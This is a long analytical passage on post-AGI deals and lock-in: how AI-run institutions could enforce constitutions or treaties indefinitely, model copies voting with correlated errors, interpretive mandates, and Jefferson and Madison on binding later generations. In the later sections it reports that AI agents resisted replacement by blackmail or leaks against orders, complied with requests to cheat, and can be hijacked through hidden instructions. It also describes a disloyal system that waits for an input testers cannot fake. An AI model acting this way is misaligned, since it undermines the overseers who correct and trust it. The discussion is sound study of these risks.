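The analogy is limited because Rawls's imaginary negotiators know the general facts about how societies work, though not their own positions. A and B would know little about either. They would be dividing resources whose uses nobody had yet discovered, for people whose values might be very different.

The main objection to signing early, which Forethought takes seriously, is that people will later realise their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time, and not merely that they lost a bet. Countries already stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for this reason. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers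 almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

The disagreement continued in the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary posted by finm (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, doubted that wise deals would look much like those on offer. He asked why the parties shouldn't just agree on general principles now and trust wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. That would avoid locking in foolish details, but it would give great power to whoever interpreted the principles. By then A and B would know which of them was stronger, so they would no longer share the ignorance that made the bargain fair.

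The commenter OscarD wanted a more complete merger, in which the United States and China would build one superintelligence, give each country some influence over it, and let it decide how to use the resources. Two blocs expanding separately might threaten each other or waste what they were competing for. OscarD also thought that both sides might welcome a shared process of moral reflection, because each presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values. That confidence would make the deal easier to sign, but at least one side would be wrong and would find out only after the system was in charge. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, replied that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

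Forethought favours trying for early deals between great powers, with safeguards such as limits on how much anyone can commit. It thinks these are the most promising kind of early deal and the hardest to achieve. It also suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources and leave open what the owners do with them. This answers part of the objection, since A and B need to be ignorant about who will win when they agree on shares, but not when they decide how to use the resources.

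Signing early does not help A and B with enforcement, because nobody will yet have tested an AI enforcer on anything comparable. If they fixed their shares in the first year and finished the joint enforcer in the tenth, B's 5,000 units would depend for nine years on the cap on computing power keeping the two sides roughly equal.

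## How long could an AI-run institution keep a constitution in force?

Suppose that A and B finish their joint enforcer and hand over their weapons to it. The enforcer will then mostly determine how long the equal split lasts, and it may have to apply the same text for centuries under conditions its designers never saw. Under human institutions, half of all written constitutions last no longer than 18 years. But Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible but say much less about whether anyone will do it.

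### The argument

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that written texts already help religions and governments survive for centuries, because people can copy them unchanged. But a text records only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the drafters of the US Constitution about digital surveillance. An AI system could discuss thousands of difficult cases with an institution's founders, who could then save a copy of it to answer later questions.

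Engineers can protect the saved copy with *error correction*, which in its simplest form means storing the data several times and correcting any copy that differs from the majority. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden calculated this from a published failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. A single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of surviving that long. With five copies of every bit, reset daily to the majority value, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case of local accidents, would bring the total to 25 times the original data. The result holds only if someone keeps replacing the hardware and faults strike the copies independently.

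The next premise is that developers could make AI systems pursue the stored values. They could test a system in simulated crises, examine its internal workings and avoid giving it human desires such as status. Finnveden and colleagues add that the institution would need only an easier version of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban better rivals. They would not have to match the founders' values exactly. For example, a system enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

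The institution would also have to correct *value drift*, a gradual change in a system's goals as it learns. It could regularly reset systems to a tested version, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put difficult decisions to a vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds.

Finally, a dominant institution could protect itself from disruption. It would keep copies of everything important around the world, so only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together, these chips probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a long way. They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone, since it would mainly have to stop others from building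 weapons of mass destruction, amassing comparable power or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

They call the premises about storage and disruption solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they cannot identify and rule out every way a system's values might change. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a million years of stability on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stopping all change. They also think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, unless it met aliens.

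### What ended earlier regimes

History might seem to refute all this, because no government has come close to lasting so long. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of collapse may not apply to an institution run by AGI:

| Cause | Example | Why it might stop mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
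| Ageing and death | A new leader takes over with different views | AI systems do not age, and an institution can keep copies of them |
| New technology or social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution could stay ahead, and inventions would eventually run out |
| Rebellion from within | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Aligned AI systems would replace the soldiers |

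They do not present the list as complete, and the evidence for some of its items is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

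The constitutions that failed in Honduras and South Africa fit the last row best, since judges and legislators already in office brought them down. Replacing such officials with AI systems helps only if those systems keep pursuing the founders' goals, so the reply depends largely on the two premises that Finnveden and colleagues find least certain.

### Reloading the original judge

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a shorter version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He imagines a *hegemon*, meaning a single power or alliance that dominates the world, which wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

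1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcement of the constitution as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, either by letting it govern directly or by designing all military and police AI systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still have their original goals.

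MacAskill compares the last step to being able to "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" and ask them what the US Constitution means.

Suppose the constitution limits presidents to two terms. Three centuries later, a former two-term president makes a digital copy of their own mind, and the copy runs for office. The working AI systems, which have dealt with digital minds for decades, decide that the copy is a different person and may run. The reloaded original system has never encountered a digital mind, so someone has to brief it, and the briefing may influence its answer.

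Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many fresh copies, presenting the evidence to them in different orders, letting some of them review the briefings, and having them all discuss the case. They would suspect drift if the working systems plainly contradicted the text, or if a fresh copy rejected those systems' reasoning after reading an accurate summary of it. They would also be suspicious if the verdict depended on the order of the arguments. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could pick an option that was safe but not ideal, such as barring the candidate, and design weaker AI systems to keep the question from coming up again.

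Reloading the original AI removes one weakness of human courts, because nobody could replace the original the way the Honduran Congress replaced four judges. But if the engineers misunderstood the founders, every reload would restore the misunderstanding. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets could also be seriously wrong if AI systems have interests that matter morally.

### How low the failure rate has to be

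Suppose that the institution puts each disputed case to five copies and follows the majority, and that each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies err. If their errors are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one wrong majority in every 100,000 decisions. The 10 is the number of ways to pick the three copies that err.

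If an institution has the same probability *f* of failing every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, *f* has to be about 7 in 10 million. A constitution with a 50% chance of lasting 18 years has a yearly failure probability of about 3.8%, more than 50,000 times higher.

Voting among copies makes such a low rate look achievable. If the institution faced one decision a year that could destroy it, five copies would give it a 50% chance of lasting about 70,000 years, and seven would give it the same chance of lasting about 2 million. These estimates are too low if the institution could notice and reverse a wrong decision, and too high if it faced many such decisions a year.

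Natural disasters also matter over a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation for good. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To have better odds, an AI-run institution would have to be harder to destroy than humanity. It probably would be, since diseases could not infect it and it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun for years.

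The failure rate also need not stay constant. MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for a regime that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of failing in the first period. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, it has about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to pass a million years. If the risk halves each time, it has about an 81% chance of never failing. Early rulers would therefore need to improve their defences faster than new threats appeared, but they would not need a permanent solution.

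### When every copy makes the same mistake

The voting calculation depends on the copies making independent mistakes. In the table below, each copy still has a 1% chance of error, but all the copies share some of those errors:

| Share of errors common to all copies | Wrong majority with five copies | Wrong majority with seven copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 97,000 |
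| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 111 | 1 in 111 |

Even a tiny shared component removes most of the benefit of adding copies, and in current AI systems the shared component is large. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 questions to 15 models that anyone can run. The questions asked for quantities that people can only estimate, and the researchers collected 2.51 million answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions, because each model tended to miss the same questions by similar amounts. With a correlation of ρ, *N* copies are worth

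*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1. Averaging their answers typically reduced the error of a single copy by 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no consistent bias would have reduced it by at least 74%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies debate for three rounds. Disagreement fell by 93%, but the shared error did not change. This counts against a procedure in which copies of the original judge discuss a case, because their agreement would be little evidence that they were right. However, the models were small and the task was guessing numbers. All the copies also began with the same prompt, while Finnveden and colleagues would give theirs different briefings.

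Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. In the same experiment, thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, which are closer to a constitutional judge's work. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer, so better models will not necessarily make voting safer.

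Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to guard against drift that is effectively random, and relying on supervision and testing for the rest. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on *AGI and Lock-in*, doubted that this would be enough. He imagined a civilisation committed to creating as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds a persuasive argument for a more efficient way to do so, but the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the AI systems share. The supervisors would not object, because they would find the argument convincing too.

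Finnveden replied that an institution could avoid this by being "unreasonably conservative" and letting almost none of its AI systems do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea. He also guessed that competent, open-minded civilisations with plenty of time would usually reach the right answer, if there was one. This is plausible, but it assumes a civilisation that can still change its mind, which a constitution meant to last unchanged may not allow.

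### Learning without changing goals

Drift would be a much smaller problem if an AI system kept its goals in one place, separate from everything else it learned. An institution could then save the goals in an error-corrected file and let the system learn freely. When Jim Buhler raised this in the comments, Finnveden agreed that this separation would make most of the discussion of drift unnecessary.

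Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and AGI may resemble humans in this respect. A system also has to define its goals using other concepts, so learning can change the goals by changing the concepts. A two-term limit, for example, depends on the system's concept of a person.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He wrote that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but their values often change greatly, and that software can also last indefinitely but decays as the systems around it change. He also saw many good reasons to doubt that AGI would have a separate module for its values.

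*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this question. Human values change with age, hunger and social pressure, probably because those changes helped our ancestors survive. Developers need not build the same tendencies into an AI system. Resetting the system can undo other changes to its values, but a system that loses its memory every day cannot run an economy or do research. An institution would therefore have to let some systems learn for long periods, supervised by copies that had learned less and whose approval was required for each new idea.

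Testing can also miss a disloyal system, which could behave well until it received an input its testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of a very large number that nobody yet knows how to factor. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system more closely whenever such an input appears and using tools that read its internal workings. Adequate tools don't yet exist, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for them could eventually build highly transparent systems.

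As a last resort, an institution could stop learning by forbidding philosophy, and then new technology, until it faced only cases its founders had already considered. Even a value system that made no sense could survive indefinitely this way. But people would lose most of what they might want from the future, and perhaps the ability to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

### Alignment and dominance

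Nobody yet knows how to carry out the first of MacAskill's four steps reliably. Michael Plant, another commenter on *AGI and Lock-in*, saw a tension between warnings that people will use AI to lock in their values and warnings that they will fail to control AI. Finnveden answered that the two are compatible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI alignment, thinks alignment is possible in principle but doubts that humanity will manage it in time. If humanity fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to take control, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

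*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of advanced AI to a perpetual-motion machine. He argues that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. A system that modifies itself could also store some of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover it.

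His standard is stricter than the argument requires, because Finnveden and colleagues claim only a high probability of success, and a bug does lasting harm only if every other safeguard misses it. But they still need an extremely low failure rate, which nobody could confirm by experience. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly rate was below 7 in 10 million, an institution would have to run for more than four million years without failing. Its founders would have to rely instead on simulations and their understanding of how the system worked.

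The argument also assumes that the institution dominates the world from the start. Hanson objected that MacAskill described only one route to this in enough detail, a single AI system rapidly outgrowing everyone else, which Hanson thinks unlikely. In 2025 MacAskill added that very fast AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and that even without a hegemon, several powers could each last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack.

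A reader of Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether AI institutions with conflicting values would compete until natural selection decided which values survived. Trammell made the related point that an institution that used 24/25 of its storage capacity for backups might lose to one that did not. Finnveden thought only a few crucial files would need that much protection.

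A and B could become dominant without conquering anyone. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A and B would have to include or restrain any third power that might catch up.

### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not later change, but they give some reasons to expect attempts. People could start with modest protection and add to it, as with MacAskill's escape velocity. AGI might also speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to last through their own lifetimes.

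A society with some fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, this would be slightly more likely than not to happen within 700 years. This does not show which features of society would become permanent, and the chance might be much lower or fall over time.

MacAskill thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI. In Forethought's summary, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will begin within ten years. He is not confident that AGI-enforced institutions will follow, but he thinks leaders who can entrench themselves usually try to.

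Dai questioned whether it is useful to establish feasibility. He argued that if the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than the fact that the method worked. Most groups would presumably reject such a method, but a ruler who cared mainly about staying in power might accept it. Such a ruler would also most easily accept the methods, such as banning philosophy and new technology, that depend least on solving the hard problems of drift.

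## Would machine enforcement make a settlement truly binding?

A ruler who banned philosophy and new technology would leave an AI enforcer with few hard cases, but people could still look for other ways to escape the rules. The table below compares how the main devices affect the five escape routes. "Closed" means the device itself stops anyone from using a route, "narrowed" means the route becomes slower, more expensive or dependent on more people, and "open" means the device makes little difference.

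The marks assume that every machine works as designed. They also assume that nobody can alter the code contract, that the chips' owners have locked them for a fixed term, and that the joint enforcer already holds both A's and B's weapons.

| Device | Amendment | Reinterpretation | Non-enforcement | Exit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority rule | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
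| Eternity clause | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Treaty | Narrowed | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Code contract | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Chip commitment | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Treaty-following agent | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Joint enforcer | Closed | Narrowed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

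Several of these marks are disputable:

- An eternity clause closes amendment even though Honduras escaped from one, because the Honduran judges did it by reinterpretation.
- A treaty narrows replacement because the other side survives a revolution and can still insist on the terms.
- A code contract narrows exit because a party can leave whenever it is willing to lose its deposit.
- A code contract narrows replacement because users can abandon the ledger, as most of Ethereum's did after the DAO attack, but only if they move together.
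- A chip commitment narrows non-enforcement because a locked chip cannot overlook a breach, though inspectors may never find the chips that nobody declared.
- A treaty-following agent narrows non-enforcement because A's government would have to swap its agents without B noticing.
- A joint enforcer closes non-enforcement because it acts without a new human decision, but if it often missed breaches it would only narrow this route.
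- A joint enforcer closes amendment only if A and B gave it no revision rule, and replacement only while no third power can defeat it.

No device closes reinterpretation. Better engineering would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the agreements themselves.

### What the text leaves out

Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it does not specify what happens in every situation. One reason contracts are incomplete, according to Hart and Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), is that the parties often cannot describe the possible situations in enough detail for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later which one occurred.

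Someone then has to decide whatever the contract left out. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, calls the right to do so the *residual control right* and identifies it with ownership. His example is a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and has a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow it. Because the mine's owner decides which coal to dig, the owner can charge the plant a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

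A and B could face the same problem. Suppose their treaty caps the arithmetic operations each side may perform. Ten years later, A's engineers build chips that train AI models with continuous electrical signals, so there are no separate operations to count. The treaty has no rule for such chips. Under an ordinary treaty, A would decide whether to use them, because it owns the factories, and B would have to offer A something in return for restraint.

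AI could make agreements more complete. Cullen O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), which studies how to write agreements that survive the arrival of advanced AI, lists three reasons why parties leave gaps: negotiating takes time and money, people overlook possible outcomes, and nobody can be sure how a court will read the words. AI agents could draft and check much longer treaties at little cost. Chips that count their own operations would also help with the problem Hart and Moore describe, since both sides could verify the count.

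Neither improvement would help with an outcome that nobody had imagined. O'Keefe distinguishes *uncertainty*, where the possible outcomes are known, from *indeterminacy*, where they are not. Someone tossing a coin can plan for both heads and tails, but someone rolling an unseen die with an unknown number of sides does not know whether a seven is possible. A and B, signing before advanced AI arrives, mostly face indeterminacy, and a longer treaty would cover only the possibilities they could name.

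### Who fills the gaps?

A machine enforcer, rather than A's government, would decide whether the new chips count towards the cap. Its decision would depend on which model A and B chose, how its developers trained it and what instructions it had. The instructions might tell it to treat a new technology as covered unless the text clearly excludes it, or as permitted unless the text clearly covers it. The same model, applying the same treaty, would forbid the chips under the first instruction and allow them under the second. Whoever wrote the instruction would have settled the dispute years before anyone built the chips, possibly without realising it.

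In their travel contract, Ciliberto and colleagues handle a small version of this problem by fixing the AI model that rates hotels, and its instructions, when the parties sign. If the agent asks the model to rate the same hotel again, it gets the recorded rating, so it can't keep asking until it gets a favorable answer. But any bias the model had when the parties signed would affect every hotel it rated.

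Lawyers usually advise against naming a particular expert before a dispute arises because, according to O'Keefe, the expert may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by then. An AI model would not retire, but one trained before the new chips existed might handle questions about them badly. Waiting is also risky, more so with machines than with people, because once A and B knew what they disagreed about, each could privately run every candidate model on the disputed question and then insist on one that ruled in its favour. Choosing early reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because A could test the candidates on thousands of invented disputes before signing.

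Joint ownership would not settle the matter either. In Hart's example, the power plant can end the hold-up by buying the mine, but only if it can replace the mine's manager, because a manager nobody could replace could still demand a huge raise. If only A's engineers knew how to retrain the jointly owned enforcer, A would have similar power over B.

### The South African Senate with two machines

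The National Party removed Coloured voters from the common roll in the Cape in 1956 after enlarging the Senate to get the two-thirds majority it lacked. Suppose the founders of 1909 had entrusted the Cape's electoral roll to an AI system that nobody could bribe, dismiss or reprogram, and that changed the roll only when a law satisfied sections 35 and 152.

In one version, the system is instructed to apply the text. It checks whether the law concerns the protected voting rights, whether the two chambers sat together, and whether two-thirds of their total membership agreed. The 1951 law fails because the chambers sat separately. The government's "High Court of Parliament" also fails, because two-thirds of a joint sitting never approved it. In 1956 the government has 171 of 248 votes, or 69%, so the system removes the voters from the roll.

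The real court reached this result. Ten of its eleven judges upheld the scheme, and the government had recently appointed only five of the eleven, so at least five of the other six must have agreed. A machine that no government could pack would have produced the same result if it had applied those judges' reading of the text.

In the other version, the system's instructions are to apply the rule's purpose. It might conclude that the founders wanted any change to the Cape franchise to have support well beyond the governing party. To test the law, it counts the votes the government would have had in the old Senate. The government could rely on at most 30 of the 48 senators. With its 94 members of the House of Assembly, that makes 124 votes, 14 short of the 138 it needed. The law passes only because of the Senate's enlargement, so the system refuses to change the roll.

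This second system seems much better, but it has to make judgements that the first one avoids. Parliament had already added four senators in 1949 to represent South West Africa, a territory that South Africa administered. If the system ignored every new senator, it would freeze the Senate in its 1909 form. If it accepted some of them, it would need a way to tell honest reforms from evasions, and the court majority thought the government's motive was irrelevant.

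Delegates from the colonies that kept most people who were not white from voting could also have said that the rule was meant to hold the new country together until white politicians agreed on a common policy. A system enforcing that purpose might have allowed the law.

Both machines are equally hard to corrupt, but only one binds the government of 1956, because they have different *interpretive mandates*, or instructions for reading the rule. Founders who want a binding settlement therefore have to negotiate the mandate as carefully as the terms.

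A mandate to follow the purpose can also be too vague to guide anyone. O'Keefe describes two American cases about book publishing. In one, a court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the industry had standards for judging that. In the other, a court refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal of their contract, because it had no objective way to measure those efforts. There is no industry standard for judging a purpose such as preventing either power from gaining a decisive lead. A court can decline to enforce such a term, but a machine told to enforce it will act on some interpretation of it unless its instructions allow it to decline.

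### Leaving some decisions for later

O'Keefe mainly recommends that parties agree in advance to be bound by some decisions made later, with better information, and set standards to limit those decisions. His study covers five legal tools for doing this.

An *option* keeps a fixed offer open. For example, A could buy the right to use part of B's unused computing allowance in 2035 at a price agreed today. A machine could easily enforce this, because the only later choice is whether A accepts.

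Contract law also releases people from promises when an event destroys a basic assumption of the deal, though deciding when this has happened takes more judgement. In one standard illustration, a shipowner who agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must still deliver after the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. In another, the owner is released because rebels in a civil war threaten to sink every ship bound for the port. Treaty law has a similar doctrine, but no state has ever used it successfully in court. O'Keefe argues that these releases make agreements more stable, because enforcing a promise in absurd conditions would defeat what the parties reasonably expected.

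The parties can also write a broad standard into the contract, such as a duty to use professional skill, or agree to renegotiate if certain events occur. Renegotiation often fails to produce a new deal, and some arbitrators have held that a duty to negotiate is not a duty to agree. Renegotiation is also risky because if A pulls far ahead before the talks, B may get much worse terms than it had. O'Keefe suggests that the contract could make the stronger side pay heavily if the talks fail. Such a penalty would normally be worth little between two states, since the stronger one could refuse to pay. It would be more credible if A had already placed assets under a machine's control.

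The last tool is a decision by a third party, such as an expert, a standing panel or an arbitrator. An expert's ruling binds the parties, but it does not enforce itself, so the winner may have to go to court again. A machine could enforce the ruling without interpreting anything. A and B would appoint a human panel to decide whether the new chips count towards the cap, and the locked chips would apply the ruling. But people would again have discretion, and A and B would again struggle over who appoints them.

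### Updates, sabotage, court orders and mistakes

Even with a clear mandate, a party can try to change the enforcer or get rid of it. The least conspicuous method is an update. A and B could require both signatures for every update so that neither could rewrite the settlement alone, but then either could block a fix. If engineers found a flaw that let outsiders take control, A could refuse to sign the fix until B made a concession, which would be another hold-up.

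A system that nobody could update would keep its vulnerabilities while attackers improved. *Treaty-Following AI* lists several ways to hijack an AI agent, including planting hidden instructions in what it reads, forging certificates and swapping its configuration files. It also cites tests in which leading AI agents blackmailed people or leaked information when faced with replacement by a newer version, often against direct orders. An enforcer that behaved like this might resist legitimate changes as strongly as illegitimate ones.

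A could escape by destroying the enforcer if the chips run normally unless the enforcer shuts them off. If the chips instead need its continued authorization to run, destroying it leaves A with useless chips. This second design is much harder to escape, but an accident could also disable the chips. If they needed a new update every three months, a fire or a third country's attack on the update system could shut down both economies within that time. A and B would probably want a backup, but whoever controlled it could use it to escape the settlement.

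A's courts or legislature could also order officials to switch the enforcer off. Under the law of treaties, A could not use its own legislation to excuse a breach, but the officials would still be subject to A's laws and police. The imagined machine in South Africa would have had the same weakness. A simple majority in parliament could have ordered officials to ignore it and keep a new electoral roll on paper, unless the founders had entrenched the machine's authority as well as the voting rule.

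An order has less effect when nobody can shut off the system it targets. American sanctions did not stop the unalterable Tornado Cash contracts, though prosecutors could still pursue a developer. Governments can still cut the electricity to machines in their territory, so an enforcer that has to keep running despite its own government's laws needs copies abroad or weapons.

The enforcer can also be wrong. Suppose it reviews 1,000 actions a year, of which two are breaches, and judges 99% of actions correctly. It will catch both breaches in most years, but it will also condemn about ten lawful actions, so roughly five out of every six punishments will be undeserved. A human government could look into a doubtful report before punishing anyone, whereas a machine that acts without a new human decision would punish straight away. A country that suffered this repeatedly would have a strong reason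 to escape by any means available.

A right of appeal is the obvious remedy. English law lets courts overturn an expert's ruling only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias, failure to give reasons or a serious departure from the expert's instructions. Similar grounds could work for a machine, but whoever heard the appeals could also decide not to enforce the treaty. Construction contracts suggest a compromise, since the parties can agree that a dispute panel's ruling binds them only until someone reviews it. A and B could let the enforcer block an action immediately but leave any lasting punishment to a later hearing, because an unnecessary delay is easier to repair than an unjustified attack.

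### Does AI raise the price of escape or remove the possibility?

The strongest argument that AI changes only how hard a settlement is to break starts from the fact that every enforcer is a physical thing that people built. If enough people want to, they can alter it, cut off its power, build around it or move to something else. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on agreements made before AGI, makes a similarly limited claim about AI agents that obey the law. It says such an agreement "would probably not be watertight" but predicts that the parties would have much greater assurance that each will keep to it. For example, a company's AI could not illegally corrupt the people judging a dispute about the agreement.

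AI can also make a settlement easier to escape. *Treaty-Following AI* reports experiments in which people who delegated tasks to machines found ways to get them to cheat without directly telling them to. Machines also complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. An official who would hesitate to ask a colleague to breach a treaty may be less reluctant to ask a machine.

The settlement may hold even if the enforcer can be defeated, as long as trying is risky enough. In Forethought's model, A and B each hold 5,000 units after the split. Suppose that A could seize the whole 10,000 by defeating the enforcer, but would end up with 1 unit if it failed. With logarithmic utility, A would try only if its chance of success were above about 92.5%, so an enforcer that defeated one attempt in ten would deter it. If A valued every unit equally, however, it would try whenever its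 chance was better than even.

The opposing argument is that earlier settlements always depended on people, who could refuse to enforce them, and above all that the parties could release each other. According to O'Keefe, contract law usually protects the parties' right to change a contract by agreement and does not let them sign that right away. States can end any treaty if all its members consent. A joint enforcer that held every weapon and had no revision rule would remove this option. Both governments and all their citizens could agree that the settlement was a mistake and still be unable to end it. They might happen to find a flaw in the system, but they could not simply choose to break the settlement and accept the consequences.

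Code contracts, locked chips and treaty-following agents only make a settlement harder to leave, because A or B can always get out by accepting the loss or the delay. Only the joint enforcer could make escape impossible. To do so, it would have to interpret the settlement as its founders intended, remain aligned and face no stronger rival, and nobody has yet shown how to build such a system.

Leaders could also reach that point gradually. If A and B handed over their forces in ten equal rounds, after the fifth round the joint force would be as large as their remaining forces combined. That would be their last chance to change their minds, perhaps years after they signed the treaty.

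## Should later generations be bound by terms they cannot revise?

Leaders who sign a deal like A and B's and disarm in rounds can stop halfway if they change their minds, but people born after the last round will have no such option and will never have been asked whether they agreed. Thomas Jefferson raised the general question in a letter to James Madison from Paris in September 1789.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

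In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", a legal term for the right to use something and keep what it produces without owning it. Heirs often have to pay a dead landowner's debts, but only because their society's law requires it. No higher society exists to impose such a law between generations. Jefferson concluded that one generation stands to the next as one independent nation to another.

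He then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts, using the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died:

1. Imagine a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21.
2. A law adopted today has the authority of today's adults, and keeps it until most of them have died.
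3. Half of them will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.

If everyone lived to 80, the same method would give about 30 years. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that medicine will one day eliminate ageing. Jefferson's limit would then hardly restrict founders, because the people who adopted a law could remain a majority for centuries while everyone born later had to live under it.

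Jefferson cared most about debt. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from lenders in Genoa, spent the money on food and drink, and then died. The loan carried no interest for 19 years, then 12⅝% a year forever, which is roughly 5% a year on what the original sum would have grown to after compounding at 5% for 19 years. Jefferson thought the borrowers' children owed nothing. He applied the same reasoning to constitutions and ordinary laws, which he thought expired after 19 years. He wrote that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

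Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations are free because they can repeal whatever they dislike. He answered that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. Suppose 60% of voters oppose a law but its supporters control one chamber of the legislature. They can block repeal, so the law stays in force unless it needs renewal, in which case the other chamber can let it lapse.

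### Madison's answer, and Paine's

Madison replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called Jefferson's idea a great one but doubted that it could work, and he considered constitutions, debts and ordinary laws separately.

A constitution that expired every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and each approaching deadline would encourage new factions. If a deadline passed without agreement, the country would have no government.

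On debts, Madison rejected the principle itself. He argued that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state, but they also inherit the improvements the dead made and benefit from money their predecessors borrowed to repel an invasion. The dead may therefore leave them obligations, as long as these do not exceed the benefits.

If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. A farmer whose land title ran out in year 19 would not plant an orchard in year 15.

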